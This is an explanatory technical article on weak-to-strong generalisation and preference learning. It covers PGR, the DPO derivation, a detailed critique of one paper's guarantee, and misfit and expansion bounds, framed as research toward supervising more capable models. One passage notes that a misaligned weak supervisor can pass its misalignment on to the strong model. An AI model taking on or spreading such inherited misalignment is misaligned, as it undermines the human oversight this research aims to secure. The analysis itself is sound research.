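# When a weaker language model can train a stronger one: the assumptions behind weak supervision and preference learning

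## What it means for a weaker model to train a stronger one

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a model learns a task from the outputs of a less capable model and ends up better at it than that model. Most of the research concerns language models, programs that assign a probability to each possible next piece of a text. A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, a long stage of predicting text from a very large collection. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further, on far fewer examples, so that it uses those abilities as they want. These examples usually come from people or from a more capable model. In weak-to-strong training, they come from a less capable model, called the weak model, and the model that learns from them is called the strong model.

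One reason to study this is safety. Developers shape a model's behaviour largely by having people compare its answers and training it to make the preferred ones more likely. That works while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) gives the example of a model that writes millions of lines of new and possibly dangerous code, which even experts would struggle to understand. People would be the weak supervisors of such a model. This case is hard to study directly because scoring the result requires correct answers, which people may not have. If a small model takes the human's place, researchers can withhold the correct answers during training and use them afterwards to score the stronger model.

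The other reason is money. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it cost about $10,000 to have GPT-4o grade the preference data for Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models. Geng and colleagues replaced the large models that wrote the preferred responses with a single small one and cut the computation for generating data to roughly 6% of the original.

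### Three models and one ratio

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, introduced the standard experiment, which needs a task with known correct answers and three trained models. The researchers first fine-tune a small pretrained model, the weak model, on correct labels and use it to label a fresh set of examples. They then fine-tune a large pretrained model on those weak labels, mistakes included. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. This last model's score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the strong model can do with correct supervision.

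The performance gap recovered (PGR) places the second model between the other two:

PGR = (strong model on weak labels − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means training on the weak labels worked as well as training on correct ones. For example, in *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), the weak model (Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion parameters) averaged 52.6% on five multiple-choice tests of general knowledge. The strong model (Qwen3-8B) averaged 83.8% after training on the weak model's labels and 85.2% after training on correct ones. The PGR is therefore (83.8 − 52.6) / (85.2 − 52.6), or about 0.96.

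Most of that PGR was there before training. The strong model scored 77.3% untrained, which already gives a PGR of 0.76. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure from the untrained strong model instead, and find that weak labels recovered 6.5 of 7.9 available points, or 82%. Both numbers are correct. The PGR compares the strong model with its supervisor, while the 82% measures how much the training added, which is usually what someone deciding whether to train wants to know.

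PGR is also misleading when the weak model and the ceiling perform almost equally well, because the difference between them is the denominator. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) reports one PGR of about −1,315%. The strong model had fallen 3.4 points below its supervisor, which is a poor result, but the percentage exaggerates it because the gap to be recovered was only about a quarter of a point.

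PGR also depends on the combination of models, task and method, and a result may not hold if any of them changes. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on one pair of Qwen models and reached a PGR of at most 0.23 on a set of chat preferences. Nine AI agents working with the same models and data reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' most effective method then gave no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model.

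Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their experiment may be easier than humans supervising a model more capable than themselves. First, the strong model's pretraining text contains a great deal of competent human work, so the ability being tested may be easy to elicit. The text would contain no such examples of an ability beyond the human level. Second, a future model will probably have a detailed internal representation of how people judge things, which would make human mistakes easy to copy, whereas today's strong models may have no such representation of a small model's mistakes. Both points suggest that a high PGR is an optimistic estimate of how well human oversight would work. They matter much less to someone who only wants cheaper training data, because the small model is then the actual supervisor rather than a substitute for a human.

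### Three jobs for a weak model

The weak model in that experiment supplies labels. A weak model can also supply attempts at a task or responses for comparison, and the reasons for relying on it depend on which of these it supplies.

As a labeller, the weak model adds answers to existing examples, such as a chess move, a probability or a verdict on a sentence. Le and colleagues use a weak model to estimate the probability that the first of two existing responses is better, and they train the strong model on that estimate. Labelling relies on the weak model's judgement, so the labels have to favour the right answer more often than not, and the mistakes should not form a pattern that the strong model can easily learn.

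Producing attempts requires a different ability. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies agents, language models that act step by step in an environment and observe the results. The tasks take place in a simulated web shop, a set of science experiments and a simulated household. The weak model attempts each task several times, with some randomness in its choices. Each attempt produces a trajectory, the full sequence of actions and observations, which the environment scores between 0 and 1. Some of the attempts have to succeed and the environment's scores have to be right, but the weak model does not need to be able to tell a good attempt from a bad one.

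In the third job, the weak model writes responses, and training uses only the comparison between them. Geng and colleagues have Qwen 2.5 3B and the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B respond to the same prompt, then mark the 3B model's response as chosen and the other as rejected. Nobody grades either response, and both can be worse than what the strong model would have written. The method relies on the 3B model's response being better often enough, and in respects that matter.

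Any of these jobs can produce preference pairs, in which one of two responses or trajectories is marked chosen and the other rejected. The sources of error depend on which job produced the pairs. In the experiment of Le and colleagues, the weak model ranks text that it did not write. In the work of Ye and colleagues, the weak model produces both trajectories and the environment ranks them. Geng and colleagues rank responses by the size of the model that wrote them. Anyone using an existing set of pairs should find out what wrote the responses and what ranked them before judging the quality of the pairs.

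Other designs leave the strong model's parameters unchanged. *Allspark* (2026) lists several in which a small model guides a large one only while the large one generates its answer.

### Training by imitation and training by comparison

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given responses. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and training lowers it by making the response more probable. If a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole response has probability 0.36 and the loss is −ln 0.36, about 1.02. The loss does not depend on whether the response is good. The same procedure works for labels, where the response may be a single word, and for successful trajectories,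 where it is a sequence of actions.

Learning from comparisons takes a model of preference, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assumes that each response y has a numerical reward R(y), and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A reward advantage of 1 gives 0.73, and an advantage of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so comparisons don't show how good the two responses are in absolute terms. This limits their use for grading answers, but it can help weak supervision because two mediocre responses can carry the same information as two excellent ones.

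One can fit a separate reward model to such comparisons and then train the language model to earn a high reward. Because the reward estimate is reliable only for text similar to what the reward model was fitted on, this training needs a penalty on the KL divergence between the model being trained and a fixed reference model, usually the same model before this training. If p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to a response y, the KL divergence of p from q is the average of ln(p(y)/q(y)) over responses drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For example, if the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and the trained model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, about 0.19.

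Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β is a positive number that sets the strength of the brake. The best possible p is then proportional to q(y) · e^(R(y)/β): the reference model's probabilities, tilted towards high reward. Solving for the reward gives

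R(y) = β ln(p(y)/q(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains, β ln(p(y)/q(y)), is the implicit reward: β times the log ratio of the trained model to the reference model. Put into the Bradley-Terry formula, it yields the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO) for one pair:

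loss = −ln σ(β ln(p(chosen)/q(chosen)) − β ln(p(rejected)/q(rejected)))

Training normally starts from the reference model, so p equals q, both log ratios are zero, and the loss is −ln ½ = ln 2, about 0.693. The loss starts at this value for every pair, even one to which the reference model gives log-probabilities of −40 (chosen) and −38 (rejected), so that the model starts out giving the rejected response the higher probability. A first loss far from 0.693 is therefore a sign that the model in training and the reference model are not the same.

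Suppose that training moves the two log-probabilities to −35 and −43. The log ratios are now +5 and −5, the implicit rewards are +0.5 and −0.5, and the loss is −ln σ(1), about 0.31. If the model had moved the same distance in the wrong direction, the loss would be 1.31. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's update is weighted by the probability of the wrong ranking under the current implicit rewards. This weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 when the loss reaches 0.31.

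Log-probabilities of −45 and −53 would give the same loss of 0.31, although the chosen response would then be less likely than it was at the start. The DPO loss falls as the difference between the two responses widens, however the model widens it. In practice, the method was also sensitive to data and settings. In *Lecture 6* of a course on such training, Lambert recalls that people took until about the autumn of 2023, some months after the paper, to find ones that worked.

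### Why copying a weaker model should not work

Burns and colleagues found that the strong model outscored its weaker supervisor in nearly all of their settings, even though a model that learns to copy a weaker one should copy its mistakes too. They argue that with unlimited data, fitting the weak labels should lead to perfect imitation and a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero.

Their explanation is that the strong model already has most of what it needs from pretraining, so the weak model's labels only indicate which abilities to use and do not teach the task. The 77.3% that Qwen3-8B scored before this training fits this account well, as do the results of Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They tested hundreds of language model checkpoints saved during pretraining and found that the ability to surpass a weak supervisor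 appears abruptly as pretraining goes on.

Prior ability may not fully explain how a model can outperform the one that trained it. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, observe that most theoretical explanations give the second model some advantage over the first: a richer set of possible solutions, stronger safeguards against overfitting, or training that stops before it learns the first model's errors. They study models without any of these advantages. In their first setting, both models are linear regressions with the same form and training rule, and the second learns only from the first one's predictions. The second can still be more accurate because, with a limited number of examples, it cannot reproduce the first exactly, and what it loses can contain more noise than signal. In many cases it improves on the first only with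 an intermediate number of examples, because too few carry too little signal and too many bring the noise back. Linear regression is much simpler than a language model, but Zeinalpour and Najafi point to large distillation experiments in which additional labels from the teacher eventually eliminated the gain.

The puzzle is milder with preference pairs, because DPO does not aim to imitate the chosen response perfectly. It trains the model on the difference between the chosen response and a worse one, so the model can become better than the chosen responses if that difference reflects a real improvement. Geng and colleagues compared SFT and DPO on a single dataset, after removing all responses by models near or above the level of the ones they were training. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same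 responses, each paired with a worse one, raised it slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5.

This leaves three conditions, which Ye and colleagues state formally as the assumptions of a theorem. First, some setting of the strong model's trainable parameters must produce the better behaviour, because weak data can only bring out abilities the model has the capacity to represent. Second, the weak model's attempts must include successes, because failures alone contain no example of what to do instead. Third, the preference pairs must reflect real differences in quality, so that the chosen response is better at the task and not merely longer or more confident. Meeting the second condition does not guarantee the third, because a weak model may succeed often and still yield pairs whose responses differ mainly in ways that did not affect the outcome.

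## The three conditions and the guarantee built on them

Ye and colleagues use the three conditions to derive a guarantee that a strong model trained on a weak model's attempts can outscore the same model trained to imitate experts. Such a theorem would help anyone deciding whether to rely on weak supervision, since checking the conditions takes less work than running the experiment. But one step of the proof is itself an assumption, and another leaves a penalty so large that the theorem can guarantee nothing at ordinary settings.

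### What Ye and colleagues assume

The method starts by building a trajectory tree from attempts the weak model makes after SFT on expert trajectories. Attempts that take the same actions in similar situations share a path until they diverge. In the web shop, for example, two attempts might run the same search and then open different products. Each point of divergence can yield a preference pair of trajectories that begin the same way and continue differently. The environment's scores for the attempts that passed through each branch determine which trajectory is chosen.

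The strong model trains on these pairs by minimising

average over pairs of [−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))] + β · KL(strong model ‖ weak model)

where r is the implicit reward. The first part is the ordinary DPO loss, called the preference loss below. The second part is an addition. It resembles a method called HyPO, whose objective *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives as the DPO loss plus a separately weighted KL term. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, designed HyPO after proving that DPO alone can leave a model infinitely far from its reference, in KL divergence, when the data cover too few of the possible responses. The added term requires fresh samples from the model during training, which ordinary DPO does not. Since the proof relies on this term, it does not directly apply to someone who runs a standard DPO program.

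Assumption 1 is that the strong model can represent a better policy (a policy is a model considered as a rule for choosing actions). This policy must have a higher average task score than the SFT baseline, which is the strong model after SFT on expert trajectories. It must also give the chosen trajectory a higher implicit reward than the rejected one in every training pair.

The requirement about pairs is partly a requirement on the data. If the worse trajectory got the higher score by luck, the better policy still has to rank it first. A few such errors may do no harm, but many make it hard for one policy to both agree with every pair and score well. For some sets of preferences, no policy can agree with every pair. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a larger model does not help when judges prefer A to B, B to C and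 C to A, because no assignment of rewards fits a cycle. Ranking all responses to a task by one numerical score avoids cycles, but pooling the verdicts of several judges may not.

Ranking a pair correctly also doesn't guarantee that the chosen response is the more probable one, because the implicit reward measures only the change from the reference model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, work out when the rejected response remains more probable. If training maximises reward with a KL penalty, the best policy's gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses is the reference model's gap plus the difference in reward divided by β. With β = 0.1 and a reward difference of 0.5, training adds 5 to the gap. If the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response was 8 higher, it is still 3 higher after training, so the rejected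 response is about 20 times as probable as the chosen one, even though the policy satisfies the ranking requirement on that pair. This is a realistic concern when the reference is a weak model, because a model that usually fails may well give its failures the higher probability.

Assumption 2, coverage, requires a positive share α of the weak model's trajectories to be successful or of high quality. Any positive share is enough, even one in a million.

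Assumption 3 is that pairs from the tree are "significantly more informative" for DPO than random pairs. This comparison has no scale, so it could be true even if both kinds of pair were nearly useless. Ye and colleagues also explain the assumption as a claim that reducing the preference loss on these pairs goes together with a higher task score, and the proof uses this second version.

### Why successes do not make pairs informative

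Ye and colleagues write that coverage does not imply informativeness. Suppose, for example, that two branches in the web shop differ only in the order of the search words, which does not affect the results, and that any attempt succeeds with probability one half. Coverage is excellent, because half of the weak model's attempts succeed. If three attempts pass through each branch, the branches have different numbers of successes 69% of the time. Each time the numbers differ, the tree can produce a preference pair, but chance alone determines which branch is preferred.

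More attempts make this worse if any difference in score is enough to form a pair, because exact ties become rarer. With ten attempts through each branch, the scores differ 82% of the time. Requiring a large gap helps. If a pair required three successes against none, only 3% of these meaningless comparisons would pass.

Pairs can also be informative when they contain no successes. An agent that finds the right kind of product in the wrong colour has failed, but its trajectory is still a better example than one that never ran a search. Song and colleagues show that when responses share parameters, as they do in a neural network, DPO can extrapolate from pairs of mediocre responses to a good response missing from the data. Without such sharing, they show, DPO can raise the probability of bad responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* says that good responses missing from the data receive "zero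 gradient signal", which would be true of a model with a separate parameter for every response. A positive success share is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for pairs to be informative.

### What Theorem 1 promises

With N preference pairs, the theorem reads

score(trained) = score(SFT baseline) + [score(better) − score(SFT baseline)] − C · √((KL + ln(N/δ)) / N)

KL is the divergence of the better policy from the weak model, δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails, and C is an unspecified positive constant. The baseline's score appears twice and cancels, leaving the better policy's score minus a penalty. The trained model beats the baseline if the better policy beats it by more than the penalty, which shrinks as the number of pairs grows.

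The equals sign is an error, since the proof derives only a lower bound. An equation could not be right because asking for 99% confidence instead of 95% changes δ, and therefore the right-hand side, but doesn't change the trained model's score.

The success share α does not appear in the formula, yet Ye and colleagues treat their finding that a better weak model brought larger gains as confirming their theory's prediction. The most charitable reading is that α has its effect through the KL term. If the better policy succeeds at a task 90% of the time and the weak model 1% of the time, the KL divergence between them is at least 3.8, however similar they are in other respects. If the weak model succeeds half of the time, this minimum falls to 0.37. A low success rate therefore raises the minimum penalty, but the actual divergence may be much larger for reasons unrelated to success.

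Song and colleagues address coverage explicitly, proving that DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if there is a limit on how many times more probable any policy can make a response than the reference model does. In their analysis, the reference model also generates the data, as the weak model does here. A small KL divergence can't replace this limit. If the better policy gives a response a probability of 1% and the reference model gives it one in ten billion, the ratio is a hundred million, but the KL divergence can be as low as 0.17. The data would almost never contain that response, and a bound that depends only on the KL divergence would barely reflect the problem.

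### The proof, step by step

The proof assumes that training finds the minimum of the objective, which is a model's preference loss on the sample plus β times its KL divergence from the weak model. By definition, the trained model's value of this objective is then no larger than the better policy's. Real training takes a limited number of gradient steps and usually stops above the minimum. Wills and colleagues, who prove a related bound, handle this by adding the remaining optimisation error to the result, and the same fix would work here.

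The next step moves from the loss on the sample to the true loss, which is the average loss over all pairs the same process could have produced. The gap between them usually shrinks roughly as 1/√N. Ye and colleagues invoke PAC-Bayesian bounds, a standard family of results about this gap, but their argument lacks several things these bounds need.

First, the pairs should be independent, but pairs from one tree share a task and often most of their actions, so 10,000 of them may carry much less information than 10,000 independent pairs. ScienceWorld, the set of simulated science experiments, has only 1,483 training tasks. The loss should also have an upper limit, but the DPO loss has none because a model can be wrong about a pair by any margin. Finally, the KL divergence in a PAC-Bayesian bound compares two probability distributions over models, one fixed before seeing the data and one chosen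 afterwards. Ye and colleagues replace this with the divergence between the trajectories of two particular models. They write that it captures the relevant complexity, but they give no derivation.

Wills and colleagues prove a more careful version of the guarantee. They assume independent pairs, use a simple type of neural network, and clip every implicit reward to a range from −B to B. With B = 5, 10,000 pairs and 95% confidence, one term of their bound on the excess loss is 0.27, and the bound adds more for the flexibility of the network. They also prove that the shortfall in ranking accuracy is at most √(2 × excess loss). An excess loss of 0.27 gives a limit of 0.74, which is larger than the shortfall from coin flipping could be. To guarantee a shortfall of no more than 10 percentage points, the excess loss would have to be 0.005 or less. Bounds of this type are loose at realistic sample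 sizes, so these figures don't show that DPO ranks badly in practice.

The last step connects the preference loss to the task score:

score(better) − score(policy) ≤ ζ · [loss(policy) − loss(better)]

where ζ is a positive constant. Ye and colleagues posit this inequality for policies close to the better one. They refer to the appendix for its derivation, but the appendix only restates it and appeals to Assumption 3. It is the second version of that assumption written as a formula, and the whole result rests on it, since everything before it concerns the loss on pairs and says nothing about how well the model performs.

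The inequality can fail even when every pair is correct. For example, a task might have three possible trajectories that score 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The only preference pair ranks the 0.8 trajectory above the 0.4 one, and β is 0.1.

| Policy | Probability of 0.8 trajectory | Probability of 0.4 trajectory | Probability of 0 trajectory | Average score | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.693 |
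| Better | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.626 |
| Degraded | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.585 |

The degraded policy has the lowest preference loss and by far the worst score. It lowers the probability of the chosen trajectory but lowers that of the rejected one even more, and the freed probability goes to a trajectory outside the pair. The right-hand side of the inequality is then negative and the left-hand side is positive, so no positive ζ satisfies it.

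The separate KL term would prevent this particular failure. It adds 0.17 to the degraded policy's loss and 0.02 to the better policy's, which gives the better policy the lower total loss. Ordinary DPO has no such term. The degraded policy is not close to the better one, but the proof does not show that the trained model will be.

Wills and colleagues prove that a low preference loss leads to accurate ranking relative to the reference model, but they say explicitly this does not show that the model gives better responses.

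### A penalty that more pairs do not remove

Putting the three steps together gives the proof's actual conclusion:

score(trained) ≥ score(better) − ζ · [β · KL + sampling term]

The sampling term shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but β · KL does not. In Theorem 1, the KL divergence appears only under the square root, divided by N, as if enough data would remove its effect. Ye and colleagues write that the constant C absorbs ζ and the other constants, but C cannot absorb β · KL without growing with the number of pairs.

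The fixed term can be much larger than the sampling term. Ye and colleagues use β = 0.1 in their experiments. Suppose the KL divergence between the two policies is 20, an average of 0.1 per token over a trajectory of 200 tokens. With 10,000 pairs, δ = 0.05, and the hidden constants set to 1, the sampling term is √((20 + 12.2)/10,000), or about 0.06, while the fixed term is 0.1 × 20 = 2. A million pairs would cut the sampling term to about 0.006 and leave the fixed term at 2.

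The proof limits the trained model's preference loss to the better policy's loss plus 2.06. The weak model is its own reference, so it is indifferent between the two trajectories in every pair. This gives it a loss of 0.69, which meets the limit without any training. A model that gives the chosen trajectory only a 13% chance of being the better one in every pair also meets the limit.

The problem is in the objective as well as the bound. The weak model's total is 0.69, since its KL divergence from itself is zero. The better policy's KL term alone is 2. If the strong model can imitate the weak one, exact minimisation will therefore never select the better policy, however many pairs there are. It cannot select any policy with a KL divergence above 0.69/0.1, or about 6.9. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) derives a similar limit for reward maximisation with a KL penalty,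 where the best policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 1/β, or 10 here.

This also limits when the theorem can be informative. Suppose ζ is small enough for the proof to place the trained model above the SFT baseline even though β · KL is more than 0.69. The weak model's loss exceeds the better policy's by at most 0.69, so the posited inequality, if it holds for the weak model, places the weak model above the baseline too. But in ScienceWorld the weak model scored 41.2, below the baseline's 53.6. So with β = 0.1, the guarantee adds something only if the better policy is within a KL divergence of about 6.9 from the weak model. If the inequality is instead assumed to hold only in a region that excludes the weak model, the proof must show that the trained model ends up in that region, which it does not do.

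The appendix of Ye and colleagues' paper provides a repair. They derive the objective from Bayes' rule, treating policies far from the weak model as less probable in advance and each preference pair as evidence. This derivation sums the losses of all pairs and adds β · KL once. Dividing by N to average the loss therefore gives the KL term a weight of β/N, whereas the printed objective gives it the full weight β. With the smaller weight, the fixed term in the example falls from 2 to 0.0002 and shrinks toward zero as the data grow, which roughly matches the theorem. But this is a different training method. With 10,000 pairs, its KL term is too weak to restrain the model noticeably and would no longer prevent the degraded policy in the table.

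### Whether uninformative pairs are harmless

Ye and colleagues also claim that the method fails safely. They write that if the weak model's attempts are all alike, or the pairs carry no information, training "naturally reduces to the SFT strong model" without harming it, and they attribute this to the KL term. This may be the paper's most attractive claim for someone considering weak supervision, because it would mean that trying the method risks only wasted computation.

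The guarantee does not follow from the stated objective. If the attempts are all alike, the tree has no points of divergence and there are no pairs. Only β · KL(strong model ‖ weak model) remains, and it is smallest when the strong model behaves exactly like the weak model. Nobody would train on an empty dataset, but pairs with random labels have the same result. If each trajectory in a pair is equally likely to be the chosen one, the average loss is lowest when neither is favoured, and the KL term again favours a copy of the weak model. Training that starts from the SFT baseline and stops early may not move the strong model far towards the weak one, but in that case the protection comes from stopping early rather than from the objective.

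One of the paper's own results is consistent with such a pull. In ScienceWorld, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the trained model's average reward from 54.9 to 49.2, below the baseline's 53.6. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting to the reference policy. One comparison cannot settle the cause, but it shows that the method can make the strong model worse. They found no harm with a much weaker supervisor in the web shop, but that supervisor still succeeded often, so the test does not cover pairs that carry no information.

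The claim becomes more plausible if the reference model is the SFT baseline. The baseline is then the best solution for uninformative pairs, provided there are enough of them for the random labels to cancel out. With a limited number, the model can lower its loss by memorising which trajectory happened to win in each pair, so training need not return it to the baseline. Changing the reference model would also change the theorem, because the KL divergence would then be measured from the better policy to the baseline instead of to the weak model.

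Even with the baseline as reference, the KL term gives only limited protection against consistently misleading pairs, such as those that reward long trajectories whatever their outcome. Suppose the baseline succeeds at a task 90% of the time. A policy that always fails, but otherwise chooses among failures just as the baseline does, has a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3. With β = 0.1, this adds 0.23 to the objective. If the misleading pairs make this policy's preference loss lower than the baseline's by more than 0.23, the objective favours the policy that always fails. Ye and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem as a limitation, writing that a misaligned weak model can pass its misalignment on to the strong one.

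### What the argument still establishes

A conditional result still holds after these corrections. Suppose that training comes close to the minimum, that there are enough pairs given the strong model's flexibility, that the pairs are independent enough and the implicit rewards limited, and that β · KL is small compared with 0.69. Then the trained model's preference loss on new pairs will not be much higher than the better policy's. If a lower loss also goes with a higher task score among the policies that training produces, the trained model will score almost as well as the better policy, and possibly above the SFT baseline. The argument does not require the weak model to perform as well as the strong one. It explains how imperfect attempts could produce a better model than expert imitation does, but it does not predict that they will in a given case.

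A user has to establish the link between loss and score by experiment. One way is to save the strong model at several points during training, then measure each saved model's preference loss on held-out pairs and its score on new tasks. If the score stays flat or falls while the loss goes down, the pairs are not informative in the sense the proof requires, however many successful trajectories they contain. A rising score supports the link only for the models tested. The same pairs may stop helping if training continues, or if a different β lets the model move further from its reference.

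## Checking that the strong model can represent the better behaviour

The guarantee of Ye and colleagues assumes that the strong model can represent a better policy. It makes sense to check this condition first, because good data cannot compensate if it fails. But it is easy to check the wrong thing, since discussions of weak supervision often conflate three claims about a model and a behaviour.

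A model can represent a behaviour if some setting of its trainable parameters would produce it. A newly initialised network can therefore represent everything that a pretrained network of the same design can, even though it has learned nothing. A stronger claim is that the model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining, which would explain how a few thousand flawed labels can be enough. Even if the model can represent the behaviour, the planned training may not reach it with the available data, loss and number of steps. For example, the objective of Ye and colleagues can rule out a policy that the strong model could easily represent, because that policy is too far from the weak model.

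Whether the strong model can represent the better behaviour also depends on which parameters the training adjusts. Burns and colleagues trained strong models on correct labels for several language tasks. Average accuracy was 82% when they fine-tuned the whole model and 72% when they trained only a linear classifier on its final activations (the numbers its last layer computes for each input). They conclude that for most of these tasks a linear classifier cannot fully capture the best solution, although the whole model can produce it. Anyone training only a small part of a model should therefore check what that part can represent.

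### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove what representability is worth in a simple case. The models predict a number, such as the solubility of a molecule, and a model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the correct values. The strong model trains on the weak model's predictions. Its misfit is the average squared difference from those predictions that remains after training. Under the conditions below,

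error of strong model ≤ error of weak model − misfit

If the weak model's error is 0.20 and the misfit between the strong model and the weak model's labels is 0.08, the strong model's error is at most 0.12. A larger misfit means a larger improvement over those labels.

The proof is short. Let w be the weak model's prediction, s the strong model's and t the correct value. Since w − t = (w − s) + (s − t), squaring and averaging gives

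avg (w − t)² = avg (w − s)² + avg (s − t)² + 2 avg (w − s)(s − t)

This step needs the squared loss. The weak model's error (0.20) equals the sum of the misfit (0.08), the strong model's error and a cross term. If the cross term is not negative, the strong model's error is at most 0.12.

To see why it is not negative, move the strong model's predictions a small fraction ε of the way from s towards t. The target t must be representable, or there would be nothing to move towards. The set of functions that training chooses from must also be convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members, or the intermediate point might lie outside it. Training has already found the function closest to w, so the move cannot bring the predictions any closer to w. It changes their average squared distance from w by

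2ε avg (w − s)(s − t) + ε² avg (s − t)²

This change must be zero or positive. When ε is tiny, the second part is negligible compared with the first, so the first cannot be negative. The argument holds for any weak model, whatever errors it makes.

When training can select any linear function of the strong model's features, the cross term is exactly zero. The 0.08 is the part of the weak model's error that the strong model cannot represent, and the 0.12 is the part it can represent and therefore copies. So the strong model must be able to represent the target, but it improves on the weak model only because it cannot represent some of the weak model's mistakes.

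If the strong model cannot represent the target, its misfit, or disagreement with the weak model's labels, can reflect a loss instead of a gain. For example, if the weak model were perfect, a misfit of 0.08 would be the strong model's error. Charikar and colleagues confirmed this by swapping the two models in their simulations, which turned the gain into a loss of about the same size. The same thing happened without a swap when they gave both networks too little pretraining data, because the smaller network then learned the better features. Frequent disagreement with the labels therefore doesn't show that the strong model has improved on them, and the model with more parameters is not always the strong one.

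The guarantee may not hold if the strong model can only nearly represent the target. Charikar and colleagues add a correction proportional to the square root of the smallest error the strong model can achieve. With unlimited data and the numbers above, the steps of their proof guarantee an improvement only if that smallest error is below 0.002, a hundredth of the weak model's error. Limited data adds further corrections, which shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

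In experiments, the gain followed the misfit more closely than such loose bounds would suggest. Charikar and colleagues used a language model pretrained on descriptions of molecules as the strong model and several much smaller ones as weak models, and trained a linear layer on each to predict chemical properties. They propose choosing the resulting strong model with the lowest value of the weak model's error minus the misfit. On two of three datasets this picked the strong model with the lowest true error, and on the third it picked one with an error of 5.0 when the best had 3.8. The difference was useful for ranking but was not a valid upper limit on the error. On one dataset all eight strong models had errors above it, and on another it was sometimes negative, which a squared error cannot be. Computing it also requires correct labels, because it includes the weak model's error.

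Language models usually train with cross-entropy, the negative log-probability loss of SFT, and the functions a whole network can produce do not form a convex set. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. It also replaces convexity with a weaker condition by letting the strong model be a weighted average of k models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows. However, a single fine-tuned network is not such an average. The original theorem fits best when only the last linear layer is trainable, but that is also where it is most doubtful that the strong model can represent the better behaviour, judging by the 72% and 82% above.

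### When mistakes are harder to learn than the task

In classification, mistakes may be hard to copy because they conflict with what the strong model does on similar examples. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses film reviews as an example. In place of a weak model, a crude rule labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and leaves it unlabelled if they occur equally often. A strong model that only counts words can reproduce this rule perfectly by ignoring every other word. It could represent a much better classifier, but nothing in the training labels favours one. A linear classifier on sentence embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings close together, cannot easily copy the rule because it cannot easily separate reviews by a single word.

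Lang and colleagues make this precise with a condition called expansion. They define each example's neighbours, here its paraphrases, and look at the weakly labelled reviews of one true class. The condition covers every sufficiently large set of correctly labelled reviews that some strong model could classify correctly and consistently with their neighbours. If such a set contains a share P of the correctly labelled reviews, its neighbours must include more than a share c · P of the wrongly labelled ones. For negative reviews, they measured c at 0.848. A strong model that correctly classifies about 90% of the correctly labelled reviews, and gives neighbours the same label, would then also correctly classify at least 76% of the wrongly labelled ones.

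For a perfectly consistent strong model, the resulting bound is

true error ≤ disagreement with weak labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

where α is the error rate of the weak labels. On negative reviews the weak labels were wrong 11% of the time and the strong model disagreed with 12% of them, so the bound is 9%. The actual error was 4% in the worst of five runs. On positive reviews c was only 0.497, the weak labels were wrong 33% of the time and the disagreement was 29%. The bound is then 37%, which promises no improvement, and the strong model's error was indeed 35%, slightly worse than its labels. The same model and the same rule thus gave opposite results for the two classes, which an average over both would have hidden. On reviews without the two words, where the rule gave no label at all, the strong model's errors were 16% and 29%, much better than guessing.

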